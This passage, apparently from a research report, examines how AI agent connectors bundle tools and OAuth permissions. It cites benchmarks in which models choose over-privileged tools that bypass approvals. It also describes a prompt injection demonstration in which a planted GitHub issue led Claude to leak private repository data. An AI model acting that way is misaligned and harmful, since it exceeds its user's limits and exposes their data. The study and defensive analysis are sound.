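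Wang (2026), in *Competition and Privacy*, studied what happened when competition fell. In 2017 China restricted the tools people used to reach banned foreign apps, so permitted Chinese apps in categories such as news and chat lost some of their competitors. Wang compared more than 300,000 installation packages from before and after the change, using categories such as banking and weather as a baseline. The permitted apps began to request significantly more permissions without becoming noticeably more complex. Wang attributes this to users having fewer alternatives, which left developers freer to collect data and compete for attention. The government was also tightening its control of the internet then, which may have affected news and chat apps in ways unrelated to competition.

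Connector vendors may have less to gain from extra data than developers of free apps do, because many already charge for the underlying service and store the customer's data there. They may still have market power, because a company that keeps all its files in one service won't move them just to get a narrower connector. A customer can sometimes choose another vendor's connector for the same service, but this doesn't guarantee less access, as Composio's calendar-sharing tools show.

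### Other explanations and the case for bundles

Some excess access brings the vendor no obvious benefit. Ma and colleagues found database privileges that went unused, for example, and Android developers have requested permissions by mistake. In other cases the vendor can't request narrower access because the API's owner doesn't offer it. Google's scopes, for instance, don't separate creating calendar events from deleting them.

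Customers may also want broad connectors, as the popularity of general-purpose tools in Stein's download figures suggests. Even if no single customer wants everything, a vendor may need a large bundle to satisfy all of them. Suppose each user of Google's nine-tool calendar connector needs only three tools, but not the same three. Google might have to build all nine, leaving each user with six they don't need. A vendor could end up with such a bundle without intending to collect data or avoid a later request. But this doesn't explain why the vendor wouldn't let each user choose three.

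One reason is that users often can't choose in advance which tools they will need. A person who connects a calendar to check Thursday's meetings may want to move one of them a minute later. The agent also decides on some steps only as it works. To move a meeting, it may first have to look up the other guests' availability, which the user never mentioned. If the connector lacks a tool for one step, the whole task can fail, and the tools for the other steps become much less useful.

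A bundle also spares users from repeated requests, which they may stop reading. Privacy International fears this will happen with approval prompts. One request at the start could protect users better than ten later ones that they accept automatically. But users may not read the first request carefully either, and at that point they know the least about what they will ask the agent to do. A later request is easier to judge because the user can see which task it is for. Which approach works better probably depends on how often requests appear. A connector that asks once before its first change to a calendar is unlikely to make users stop reading, but one that asks separately for each of nine tools might.

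There is no direct evidence of connector vendors' motives. Studies of mobile apps show that incentives can lead developers to request unnecessary access, but they don't show that this is why connectors have it. Mastouri and colleagues could see which operations vendors left out, but not why they kept the rest. Vendors and hosts could supply much of this evidence from records they may already have, such as how many people abandon a connector at the first consent screen and how many leave after a later request. A host could also run an experiment, offering some new users the full bundle and others a read-only version that asks for write access when they first need it. If about as many people kept using the read-only version, fear of losing users would no longer be a good reason to ask for everything at once.

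## Does the cost of context make bundles smaller or tools coarser?

Even when nothing goes wrong, a large bundle takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, because the host has to describe every tool to the model. A vendor can save room by offering fewer tools, which usually leaves the agent with less power, or by packing the same operations into broader tools, which leaves the agent's power unchanged but makes that power harder to restrict. GitHub has done both, and Cloudflare has put its whole API behind two tools.

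### What a tool costs before anyone uses it

The host sends the model the tool lists of all connected servers together, as *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) describes. This text is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tool often takes 200 to 500 tokens, but the range is wide. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, GitHub's 35 tools take about 26,000 tokens and Slack's 11 take about 21,000.

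Without special handling, the host sends the whole list again on every turn of the conversation. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) gives the total for K turns and N tools, where τᵢ is the length of tool i's definition:

total = K × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N)

With 120 tools averaging 395 tokens each, every turn carries 47,400 tokens of definitions, or about 1.42 million over 30 turns. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, the definitions would cost about $4.27 per conversation, though AI companies often charge less for text their systems have recently processed. The user or the host usually pays, so the cost affects the connector's vendor only if the payer complains or leaves.

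Long lists can also make the model choose the wrong tool, but the size of this effect varies a lot. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small models and found that each lost nine or ten percentage points of accuracy as the list grew from 10 tools to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) tested larger models and found only a slight decline.

Even a short list of tools can contain distractions. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 either five tools for every request or a list that varied in length with the request and was usually shorter. It chose correctly 87.1% of the time with five tools and 93.1% with the adjusted lists. Similar names may matter as much as the number of tools. Anthropic gives the example of one tool that notifies a user and another that notifies a channel.

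The effect on token use is more certain. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) gave an agent built on the Qwen model ten tasks with tool catalogs of different sizes. Going from 42 tools to 200 nearly doubled the tokens used per task, from about 87,000 to 164,000, but the agent completed nine of the ten tasks both times. With 2,000 tools, the definitions no longer fit in the context window, so the agent couldn't run.

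### GitHub's smaller default

GitHub's MCP server lets agents work with users' code repositories, issue reports and pull requests (proposed changes). GitHub published the server's code in April 2025, and outside contributors soon began adding missing features. Morrow (2026), who leads the server's development, reports in *Scaling GitHub for your Agents* that after about a month of additions, agents were getting worse at using GitHub and running out of context sooner. Morrow recalls a peak of more than 100 tools. Much of this growth came from people adding tools they wanted, which supports the view that demand causes some of the excess.

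The blog post *stop polluting context let users disable individual mcp tools* (August 2025) counted 91 tools in GitHub's server. They took up 46,000 tokens, nearly a quarter of the context window of Anthropic's leading models at the time. GitHub's own count soon afterwards was higher. *Adding default toolset grouping* (tonytrg, 2025), a proposed change to the server's code, reported 102 tools taking up 64,600 tokens, with every tool switched on by default.

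GitHub had already sorted the tools into groups, called toolsets, that users could switch on or off by editing a few lines of settings, but hardly anyone did. One of Morrow's slides read, "Everyone used the default settings." In October 2025 GitHub therefore used records of agents' tool calls to limit the default to the five most-used toolsets: repositories, issues, pull requests, users, and basic information about the current account. This left 52 tools and 30,300 tokens, a cut of 53%.

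According to tonytrg in *Improving GitHub MCP Server Performance and Resource Consumption*, the toolsets GitHub dropped from the default include those for security alerts, notifications and Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs such as tests and software releases. When a user accepts the new default and asks about an issue, the agent no longer has a tool for starting these jobs, even if an attacker hides an instruction to start one in the issue's text. Users who need the tool can switch it back on.

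The smaller default set of tools doesn't reduce what the token permits. GitHub's documentation (2026) lists the same scope, `repo`, for reading an issue, editing one and starting an automated job. Anyone who stole the token could do as much as before, and so could an agent with another route to GitHub's API.

GitHub said it made the change to lower costs, speed up responses, improve tool choice and address complaints from users. tonytrg didn't list security as a reason, so commercial pressure led a vendor to give agents less access. This is some evidence against the idea that vendors only hear about missing tools. But GitHub's users are mostly developers, who can measure how many tokens a connector uses. Someone who connects a calendar to a chatbot is much less likely to notice the token use.

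The new default also reflects what is popular across all users, which can be very different from what one user needs. GitHub gives the example of someone who only reads files and pull requests. That person needs two tools, but loading the two toolsets that contain them brings in 27 tools.

### Merging tools removes choices

GitHub also began merging tools. It first combined six tools for reading pull requests into `pull_request_read`, and in a later release it combined four tools for reviewing pull requests into `pull_request_review_write`. The model selects an operation in a merged tool through an input called `method`.

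A review is a set of comments on a proposed code change. The reviewer can keep it as a private draft, which GitHub calls a pending review, and then submit or delete it. The table shows what a user could do with a host's switches for individual tools before and after the merger.

| What the user wants to allow | With four separate tools | With the merged tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, submitting and deleting | Leave all four on | Leave it on |
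| Drafting and submitting, but no deleting | Block `delete_pending_pull_request_review` | Accept deletion or lose all four operations |
| Drafting only, so that a person submits | Block the other three tools | Accept submission and deletion or lose all four operations |

Submitting a review may be riskier than deleting one, because a submitted review can approve a change to the code, while deletion destroys only unpublished comments. A company might reasonably want its agent to draft reviews and a person to submit them, but it can't set that rule with a single switch.

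The merger left the agent's capabilities C unchanged, but the user lost most of the ways to reduce them. With one switch instead of four, the user has two possible combinations instead of 16. A host could restore some of that choice by applying a different setting to each value of the `method` input, but Claude's settings cover a whole tool. An approval prompt could also show which method the model chose, if someone is there to read it.

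Some mergers remove little useful choice. For example, few people would want to let an agent read a pull request's comments but not its status. GitHub has also kept reading and writing in separate tools. This matters because the server's read-only mode removes every tool that can change something, even if the user has asked for that tool by name.

Morrow reports that about 17% of users turned read-only mode on. That is a large share for a setting people have to find for themselves, and it suggests demand for less powerful agents. The mode relies on the read-only annotation that MCP already defines, so any host could offer the same choice for every connector. Hosts weren't doing so at the time of Morrow's talk in April 2026.

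A different merger would have broken this mode. The August blog post urged GitHub to let users disable individual tools, partly for security, but it also suggested merging `list_issues`, `search_issues` and `update_issue` into one. Anyone who then wanted an agent to read issues would have had to let it change them too. Both suggestions save tokens, but they have opposite effects on access.

Merging tools also helps the model only up to a point. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) tested models on the same operations, divided into tools at several levels of detail. Moderate merging generally worked best. With tools merged as far as possible, the models completed only 36% of tasks, and the share of cases in which they called no tool rose from about 10% to 28%. Weaker models suffered most. A very broad tool is easier for a model to choose, but its inputs are harder to fill in.

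### Getting the choices back

GitHub has since given users two more ways to shorten the list. One is to name the individual tools they want. GitHub found that loading three to ten popular tools used roughly 60% to 90% less context than loading the default toolsets. Picking tools this way brings the tool list close to least privilege, but the smallest unit a user can pick is still a merged tool.

In April 2026 the developer mattdholloway described the problem to colleagues in *OSS granular PRs and issues toolsets* (2026): "you either get all of `issue_write` or none of it". The proposal split the merged writing tools into 20 narrow ones, with separate tools for changing an issue's title, labels and state. By June GitHub had added narrow tools to the server, but they were off unless someone turned on a feature flag. Few people changed the earlier defaults, so most users will probably never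 see the narrow tools.

The narrow tools all need the same `repo` scope as the tools they replace, so they help only where the vendor's or the host's tool settings limit access. There is also some pressure to make them broader again. In June a contributor, MayorFaj (2026), in *enhance update_issue_labels tool with method options*, proposed giving the label tool its own `method` input because it could only replace an issue's whole set of labels, which made it awkward to add or remove one. That reason is sensible and unrelated to tokens. However, a user who wanted to allow adding labels but not removing them would need a separate tool for each action.

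With GitHub's other addition, from January 2026, the server checks the scopes of the user's token at startup and hides any tool that needs a scope the token lacks. This applies to classic personal access tokens, an older kind of key that users create by hand. With OAuth, the server can instead ask for a missing scope when the agent needs it.

This filter saves context but doesn't change C, because it removes from the tool list T only actions that were already outside the token's scopes S and would have failed. It helps safety indirectly by giving people a reason to create narrow tokens, since a shorter list and fewer failed calls make the agent work better.

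Not all users get that reward. Morrow says that many people's tokens were long-lived and over-privileged. The filter can hide few tools from agents using such broad tokens. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which let users set permissions more precisely. But the server shows every tool to an agent with a fine-grained token and relies on the API to refuse calls the token doesn't permit, so the users who set permissions most carefully don't get a shorter list either.

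### Cloudflare's 2,500 endpoints behind two tools

Cloudflare provides network services for websites, such as directing visitors to the right server and blocking attacks. Its API has more than 2,500 endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests for particular operations. Carey's *Code Mode* reports that a separate tool for each endpoint would take about 1.17 million tokens in total, more than the leading models' context windows can hold. That is roughly 470 tokens per tool, which is an ordinary length, so the total is too large because there are so many tools.

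Cloudflare first built separate MCP servers for individual products, but it couldn't update them by hand fast enough to keep up with its own API. It then built one server with two tools, `search` and `execute`, which together take about 1,000 tokens. Both tools run programs that the model writes.

Suppose a user asks the agent to protect a website from a flood of hostile traffic. The model writes a short program that searches the API's machine-readable description for relevant endpoints. `search` runs the program and returns a few matches, so the rest of the description never enters the context window. The model then writes another program that calls the endpoints it has chosen, and `execute` runs it on the user's account. In Carey's version of this example, the agent made four tool calls to find the right endpoints and check the existing protections.

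This design seems to work well for the model. *Beyond Plain MCP* also tested an agent that wrote code to call its tools. With 2,000 tools, which was too many for the ordinary agent to run, the code-writing agent completed nine of the ten tasks and used about 14,000 tokens per task.

This design leaves the host with almost nothing to block. `execute` is a generic executor, like the database tool `execute_sql`, so the host can either allow everything the token permits or block the tool and make the connector useless. Blocking `search` wouldn't help much, since the model may be able to call an endpoint without looking it up.

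Connector drift also becomes harder to see. When Cloudflare adds a product to its API, the two existing tools can reach it without new definitions. A customer who compares tool lists before and after would find no difference, and a tool count like PromptArmor's would stay the same.

Cloudflare puts the limit in the token. Users choose permissions when they connect, and the server restricts the token to those, so the agent "only gets the capabilities the user explicitly granted", in Carey's words. This is a good but partial solution. If the user withholds permission to change security rules, no program the model writes can change them, whether the user or an attacker prompted it. Unlike a host's switch, the restriction also holds if someone steals the token.

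But users still have to choose permissions before they know what they will ask for, and they can choose only from those on offer. If a single permission covers both creating and deleting a rule, as Google's does for calendar events, the host cannot separate them. If Cloudflare's users are like GitHub's, most will accept the first selection they see, so the permissions Cloudflare suggests may matter more than how many it offers.

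Cloudflare runs the model's programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to files and, by default, no direct access to the internet. The programs never see the token, which makes it harder to steal but doesn't restrict what they can do to the user's Cloudflare account. For developers building similar servers, Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns that code execution "does not replace authorization" and tells them to enforce permissions and approvals in the part of the server that carries out each request. A vendor could refuse every deletion there, or ask the user first. The customer can't add such a check through the host's tool settings and has to rely on the vendor to build it.

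### When the host loads tools only as needed

Vendors merged or removed tools because hosts loaded every definition at the start. Hosts can avoid this with tool search, where they first load only a search tool and perhaps a few popular ones. To find another tool, the model searches the names and descriptions of the rest, and the host loads the definitions that match.

In an example from Anthropic, loading more than 50 tools uses about 77,000 tokens of context before any work begins. Tool search reduces this to about 8,700, including the three to five tools loaded for the task. In Anthropic's internal tests on large tool collections, tool search also raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained less because it was already more accurate with the full list. Both models are now old, so the gain may be smaller today.

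Other developers have adopted the same idea. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the code of 11 coding agents and found versions of it in several, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. One of them, Hermes, switches to tool search when definitions from MCP servers and plugins would fill more than a tenth of the context window. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes another coding agent, in which loading definitions only when needed cut their share of the context at startup from 40% to under 5%.

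Tool search may reduce accidental calls to tools the agent hasn't loaded, but it doesn't narrow access. The agent can still find and call every tool in the collection, so an instruction hidden in a web page could lead it to search for a deletion tool and use it.

Loading only the tools that match a search probably removes much of the commercial reason to keep bundles small. GitHub cut its default toolset because unneeded tools made every conversation more expensive and agents less reliable. With search, a vendor can add 100 more tools with almost no effect on users who never need them. Morrow expects that thousands of available tools could become normal and that this could reverse some earlier decisions to expose fewer.

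This is an inference, since no study has tested whether vendors add more tools once hosts offer tool search. The timing is consistent with this, because Anthropic introduced tool search in November 2025, and the connectors that joined ChatGPT's directory in May and June 2026 had more tools on average than the older ones. But vendors may have had other reasons to build larger connectors by then. A better test would compare the same vendors' tool lists before and after a host adopted tool search.

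Some penalty would remain because the search can miss the right tool. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, the step that picked candidate tools found 65% of the right ones in a catalog of 200 and 44% in a catalog of 2,000. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) also identified finding the right tool as the main bottleneck for agents with large collections. When its search returned one tool instead of five, the success rate fell from 79% to 64%. A vendor with hundreds of similar tools may therefore make its best ones harder to find. That problem seems milder than filling the context window, and users would have more trouble tracing it to the vendor.

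Tool search also weakens the case for merging tools. If a definition takes up context only when the model needs it, four review tools take up little more context than one, and the user can again choose which to block. Tool search could therefore lead to larger bundles of narrower tools, which would help customers who block what they don't need but hurt those who accept the default. GitHub could try this by turning on its existing narrow tools for users whose hosts support tool search.

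## What harm does unneeded capability do?

If hosts load tools only as needed, a large bundle has little downside until something goes wrong. An unneeded capability can then do harm in three ways. The agent may use it when a weaker tool would do, an attacker may steer the agent into using it, or a thief may steal the token and use all the access it grants without involving the agent. Researchers have measured which tools agents choose on their own in simulations. For attacks and thefts, individual cases show more clearly what narrower access would have changed.

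### When the agent picks the stronger tool

Suppose a company asks its agent to change the manager listed for one employee, Sarah Jenkins. Any of the agent's six tools can make the change. Three go through the normal human resources (HR) workflow, with its checks, notifications and audit logs. The other three have far more authority. One writes directly to the employee database, one forces the change through an IT management console, and one changes every corporate directory at once with master credentials.

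This is one of the 544 scenarios in ToolPrivBench, the benchmark that *When Lower Privileges Suffice* introduced in June 2026. Every scenario has three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a higher-privilege one.

If the agent changes the right record, the result may look the same whichever tool it used, but the choice of tool matters when the agent makes a mistake. The HR workflow might reject a wrong employee number, and its log would help someone trace the error. A direct change to the database skips those checks, and a mistake made with the master credentials could affect every directory.

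The benchmark calls a choice over-privileged if the agent uses a tool while a less powerful one that would also work remains untried. Let U be the set of sufficient tools that the agent hasn't yet ruled out, and p(t) the privilege level of tool t. Choosing tool h is over-privileged if:

p(t) < p(h) for some tool t in U

The agent has five turns. To see how it handles setbacks, the researchers made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, for reasons unrelated to permissions. In the HR scenario, the first call to one of these tools returns a message that the system is down for maintenance, but a second call would succeed.

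Of the eleven models tested, Qwen3-8B made an over-privileged choice in 64.9% of scenarios and Llama-3.1-8B in 55.9%. Both are small models that people can run on their own computers. Six of the eleven exceeded 30%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Most of these choices followed a failure. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark in October and added a version in which every tool worked the first time. Qwen3-8B then used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% when the normal tools failed at first. A vendor might therefore reduce the use of its broad tools just by making its narrow ones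 more reliable.

ToolPrivBench also sorts the scenarios by how the stronger tool goes too far:

- **Authority escalation:** it uses administrator rights where a user's rights would do.
- **Scope expansion:** it affects more people, resources or systems than the task involves.
- **Temporal persistence:** it makes a lasting change where a temporary one would do.
- **Safety bypass:** it skips a check or an approval.
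- **Data over-exposure:** it retrieves or reveals more data than the task needs.

Most models were worst at avoiding authority escalation and safety bypass. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, chose the stronger tool in 45.7% of the safety bypass scenarios but only 13.1% of those involving wider scope. The more careful models had more trouble avoiding lasting changes than safety bypass. GPT-5.2, for example, rarely bypassed a safety check (5.2%) but more often made a lasting change (16.5%). Models may recognize more easily that a tool skips an approval than that its effects will outlast the task.

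Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop models from choosing more privilege than a task needs. In one test, a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests cut the harmfulness score of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach a model to use less privilege for harmless ones, such as changing an employee's manager.

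The researchers then trained models to prefer weaker tools, first on worked examples of comparing tools' permissions and retrying after temporary errors, then on simulated tasks. In the simulated tasks, models got the highest reward for finishing with lower-privilege tools and the heaviest penalty for using a powerful tool without trying a weaker one first. This training reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with almost no loss on general tests. But the simulated tasks followed the same design as the benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks. Customers who use a hosted model must also rely on its developer to do this training.

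### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

Labeling the tools takes much less work than retraining the model. Parkinson and colleagues ran all 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions. The agent received either no extra information, an instruction to follow least privilege, a privilege label on every tool, both the instruction and the labels, or labels in the same format that gave only each tool's typical response time. The last condition tested whether any extra text would have the same effect.

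A privilege label gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a score from 1 to 10. In the HR scenario, the three normal tools were "write" tools with a score of 3 or 4, and the powerful ones were "administer" tools with a score of 8 or 9. The agent could ignore the labels.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that the labels affected most. "Too early" means before the agent had tried all three normal tools, which ToolPrivBench counts as over-privileged.

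| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Instruction and privilege labels | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

The privilege labels cut over-privileged choices by half (19.3 percentage points), but the share of scenarios in which the agent ever used a powerful tool hardly changed. With labels alone, the model often tried each normal tool once, got three temporary errors and then used a powerful tool. ToolPrivBench doesn't count that as over-privileged, even though retrying a normal tool would have worked.

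The benchmark's original results probably understate the problem for the same reason. Kimi K2.5, with no extra information, used a powerful tool too early in 18.0% of scenarios but at some point in 87.3%.

The instruction worked better on this model, probably because it also told the agent to retry a failed tool or try others at the same level. Combining it with the labels raised safe completion (the share of tasks finished without a powerful tool) from 18.8% to 51.1%. This was the largest gain for any model, but GPT-5.2 reached a higher rate, 68.9%, with the instruction alone, and adding labels didn't improve on that.

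An agent that avoids powerful tools may complete fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each normal tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, so it completed only 19.9% of tasks without extra help. A company might prefer that to a forced change in its employee database, but it would still have to finish the job itself.

The labels vendors already attach to MCP tools may not help as much. In a smaller test on 100 scenarios, showing only the class reduced over-privileged choices for one small model and had no effect on another. MCP's read-only label is coarser still, and it couldn't separate the six HR tools because all of them change data. The experiment's labels also separated normal from powerful tools perfectly, though most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. This suggests that honest labeling mistakes may do little harm,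 but also that a model may rely on a label that a vendor has set too low.

### Vague requests and convenient tools

Models do much worse on another benchmark. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on email, online shopping and file management. In one part, the model reads a request and chooses from 20 skills (packaged procedures) at five levels of privilege. In the other, the model receives a skill with written limits and a list of 56 or 62 tools, and must choose tools that stay within those limits.

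The models failed 35.5% to 52.7% of the skill choices and 45.2% to 66.6% of the tool choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 40.3% of the skill choices and 56.8% of the tool choices, although its published rate on ToolPrivBench was 2.6%.

The wording of the requests accounts for much of this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong skill 3.3% of the time when a request made the necessary level of access fairly clear, and 81.3% of the time when the wording suggested a broader task than the user needed. The broader tools in FORTIS also tend to be easier to use because they need fewer inputs, such as a folder or an account name. When this convenience was the main temptation, every model got at least 75% of the tool choices wrong.

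Some of these failures are debatable. If someone asks an agent to "sort out my inbox", a skill that covers the whole mailbox may be a reasonable choice. The tool test is also strict, because it counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privileged, even if that tool is no more powerful than the others. The failure rates also include empty or unreadable answers, which account for 14.6 points of GPT-5.5's 62.5%. But the results are still concerning, because the skill test compares privilege levels directly and people often make vague requests.

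Neither benchmark measures how often agents make these choices in ordinary use. Both simulate the tools and ensure that a needlessly powerful option is available. Models released since these experiments may do better, but FORTIS gives little reason to assume so. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both parts, while GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

Li and colleagues conclude that something outside the model has to enforce the limits, since models treat written limits as advice. In the HR scenario, a host that blocked the three powerful tools would prevent the agent from using them even if the normal ones kept failing. The company would lose nothing in this scenario, but the block could be a problem if an administrator needed to repair the database.

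### When an attacker steers the agent

A model that chooses its tools well can still do harm if it mistakes an attacker's instruction for its user's. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in May 2025 with GitHub's MCP server (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). The test account had one public code repository and several private ones. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository, and the researchers posted a report there that contained instructions for an AI agent.

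The user then asked Claude to look at the public repository's open reports. Claude read the planted instructions, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The proposed change revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. These were demonstration repositories, so there was no real victim.

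The attack needed no bug in GitHub's server, and the account's owner was entitled to read the private repositories. Approval prompts might have let the user catch the leak, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

The user's request only required reading reports in one public repository. The agent didn't need access to private repositories or the ability to publish, and removing either would have stopped this leak. GitHub's classic tokens give broad access to all of a user's repositories, while fine-grained tokens can be limited to chosen ones, according to Defra's *Official Technical Assessment*, written for UK government departments.

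GitHub has since added several defenses. In August 2025, it began checking tool calls that involve public repositories for exposed passwords and keys. In December, it added a "lockdown mode" that hides text written by people who aren't trusted to change the repository's code (GitHub, 2025). The table compares how these measures and narrower access would probably have affected the demonstration.

| Measure | Probable effect on the demonstration |
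|---|---|
| A token for the public repository only | The agent couldn't have read the private data |
| Read-only access to every repository | The agent could have read the private data but not published it on GitHub |
| GitHub's smaller default toolset | None, because it still covers repositories, issues and pull requests |
| Checking for passwords and keys | None, because a salary or a travel plan is neither |
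| Lockdown mode | The agent wouldn't have seen the planted report, or genuine reports from other strangers |

A default based on popularity drops about half the tools. But reading files and proposing changes are among the most common uses of GitHub, so it keeps the two powers that this attack combined.

Narrower access would help less if the user's task involved both repositories. For example, an agent asked to copy a fix from a private project to a public one would need to read the first and write to the second. Invariant Labs suggests allowing only one repository per session, a rule that its own product can enforce, but this would also block the copying task. Even an agent confined to the public repository could follow an instruction to post something false there if it had write permission.

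### When someone steals the token

A thief with a stolen token can send requests straight to the API, so of the four limits, only the token's scopes and the account's rights still apply. The thief can do anything in S ∩ A, no matter how well trained the model is or how careful the user is.

Something like this happened to Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. In June 2025 Context.ai released office tools whose AI agents could create documents and act in users' other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud systems. In April it learned that the intruder had probably also stolen users' OAuth tokens, and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, its collection of Google accounts and services.

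According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. The attacker decrypted some customers' environment variables, the settings that an application reads when it runs. These often include database passwords and keys to other services. Vercel told the affected customers to replace these passwords and keys immediately, since a stolen key may keep working even after a customer deletes their Vercel account.

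Vercel and Context.ai broadly agree on what happened, but each emphasizes the other's role. Vercel traces the incident to the breach at Context.ai. Context.ai adds that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to a company account. Both points can be true, and either company could have prevented the incident.

A narrower grant might well have stopped the attacker from getting any further after stealing the token, though it wouldn't have prevented the theft or the intrusion into Context.ai's systems. If the token had covered only the documents the employee wanted help with, the attacker could have read or changed those documents but probably couldn't have taken over the account. This is hard to confirm because the security company Cantina (2026) listed the exact scopes among the details still unknown after the companies' first statements in April.

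Once the attacker was inside Vercel, the scopes on the Google token no longer mattered. The damage depended on what the employee's account could reach and how Vercel stored its customers' settings. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back, and Cantina found no public evidence that the attacker had accessed any of those. The attacker read unmarked variables, which Vercel calls "non-sensitive" even though they could hold passwords and keys. Vercel has since strengthened the defaults for these variables, which suggests that it no longer wants to rely on customers to find the safer setting.

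In August 2026 Vercel released a product that replaces permanent tokens with short-lived ones for particular tasks. *The end of credential sprawl for agents* (Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko, 2026) argues that locking a token in a secure store makes it "harder to steal, but no less dangerous once stolen". The paper promotes Vercel's own product, but the Vercel incident supports the point. A token that expires within the hour gives an intruder much less time to use it. It may not help if the intruder controls the system that requests tokens, because the intruder could then request another. The damage would again depend on how much access the user had agreed to.

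## Why did OAuth permissions grow so broad?

Some connector vendors may request too much access because the API's owner offers nothing narrower. This is one of the main alternatives to blaming over-privilege on vendors' incentives, and the history of Facebook, Google, GitHub and Slack gives it a lot of support. But API owners probably had their own reasons to offer few permission choices, and broad access often survived long after they introduced narrower permissions.

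### What OAuth left to API owners

Before OAuth, an application that wanted to read someone's email or contacts often asked for their password. It could then do almost anything the account's owner could do, and the owner could cut it off only by changing the password, which cut off every other application that used it. OAuth replaced the password with a token that can limit what the application can do and that the owner can cancel separately. Google credits OAuth with helping users protect their passwords (Wen, 2018, *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem*).

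The OAuth standard defines how an application requests scopes, but each API's owner decides which scopes exist and what they permit. The standard allows an owner to create a separate scope for every operation or a single scope for everything.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize this week's email. Google lists 14 scopes for Gmail, and none limits access by date. The assistant's vendor would probably have to request `gmail.readonly`, which covers every message in the mailbox as well as the user's settings. `gmail.metadata` is narrower, but it leaves out message text. Some other scopes work only with an add-on, a small program that runs inside Gmail, so they don't suit an assistant that runs elsewhere.

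A tool that returned only the last seven days of email would limit the agent, but not a thief with the token.

Google has no scope for email drafts alone. `gmail.compose` lets an application manage drafts and also send email. If a vendor wants its assistant to write replies for the user to check and send, the token must also let the assistant send them itself.

### Facebook's all-or-nothing platform

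Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in May 2007, before it adopted OAuth, and gave users no choice of permissions. An application received the privileges of the person who installed it. It could also request information about that person's friends, who might never have heard of the application.

In *Privacy Protection for Social Networking Platforms*, Felt and Evans tested how much of this access the 150 most popular applications needed in October 2007. They installed each application on an account with almost no personal information, and tried a fuller account if it asked for more data or stopped working. Only 14 needed any private data, such as a birth date for a horoscope, but all 150 could get it. Felt and Evans couldn't see the applications' code, so some may have collected data without showing it, but the visible features wouldn't have needed that data.

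Facebook gave developers everything automatically, so they didn't cause this excess by requesting too much. They may still have benefited from having data they could use later. Facebook probably benefited too, since an interface with few restrictions made it easy to build applications that kept people on the site.

Felt and Evans proposed a design that would have withheld most of the data from developers. To show a friend's birthday, an application would put a placeholder on the page, and Facebook would replace it with the date for anyone allowed to see it, without sending the date to the developer. They concluded that nearly all of the 150 applications could work this way. The design would be less useful for an AI agent, which often has to read the data to decide what to do next.

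In April 2014 Facebook announced that users could refuse individual permissions when they logged in to an app. It also stopped new apps from collecting data about a user's friends unless those friends used the app too, and began reviewing apps that wanted more than basic information. Developers who relied on friends' data had to remove the features that needed it or find another source.

Under the older rules, a personality quiz had collected detailed information about millions of people who took it and their friends. After this became the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018, Facebook restricted its API again, according to *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021).

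### Google lets users refuse part of a request

Google had many separate scopes by 2018, but its consent screen bundled them. If an application requested access to both Calendar and Drive, Google's file storage service, the user had to accept both or go without the application. This suited vendors, because a user who disliked one permission might still accept it to use the application.

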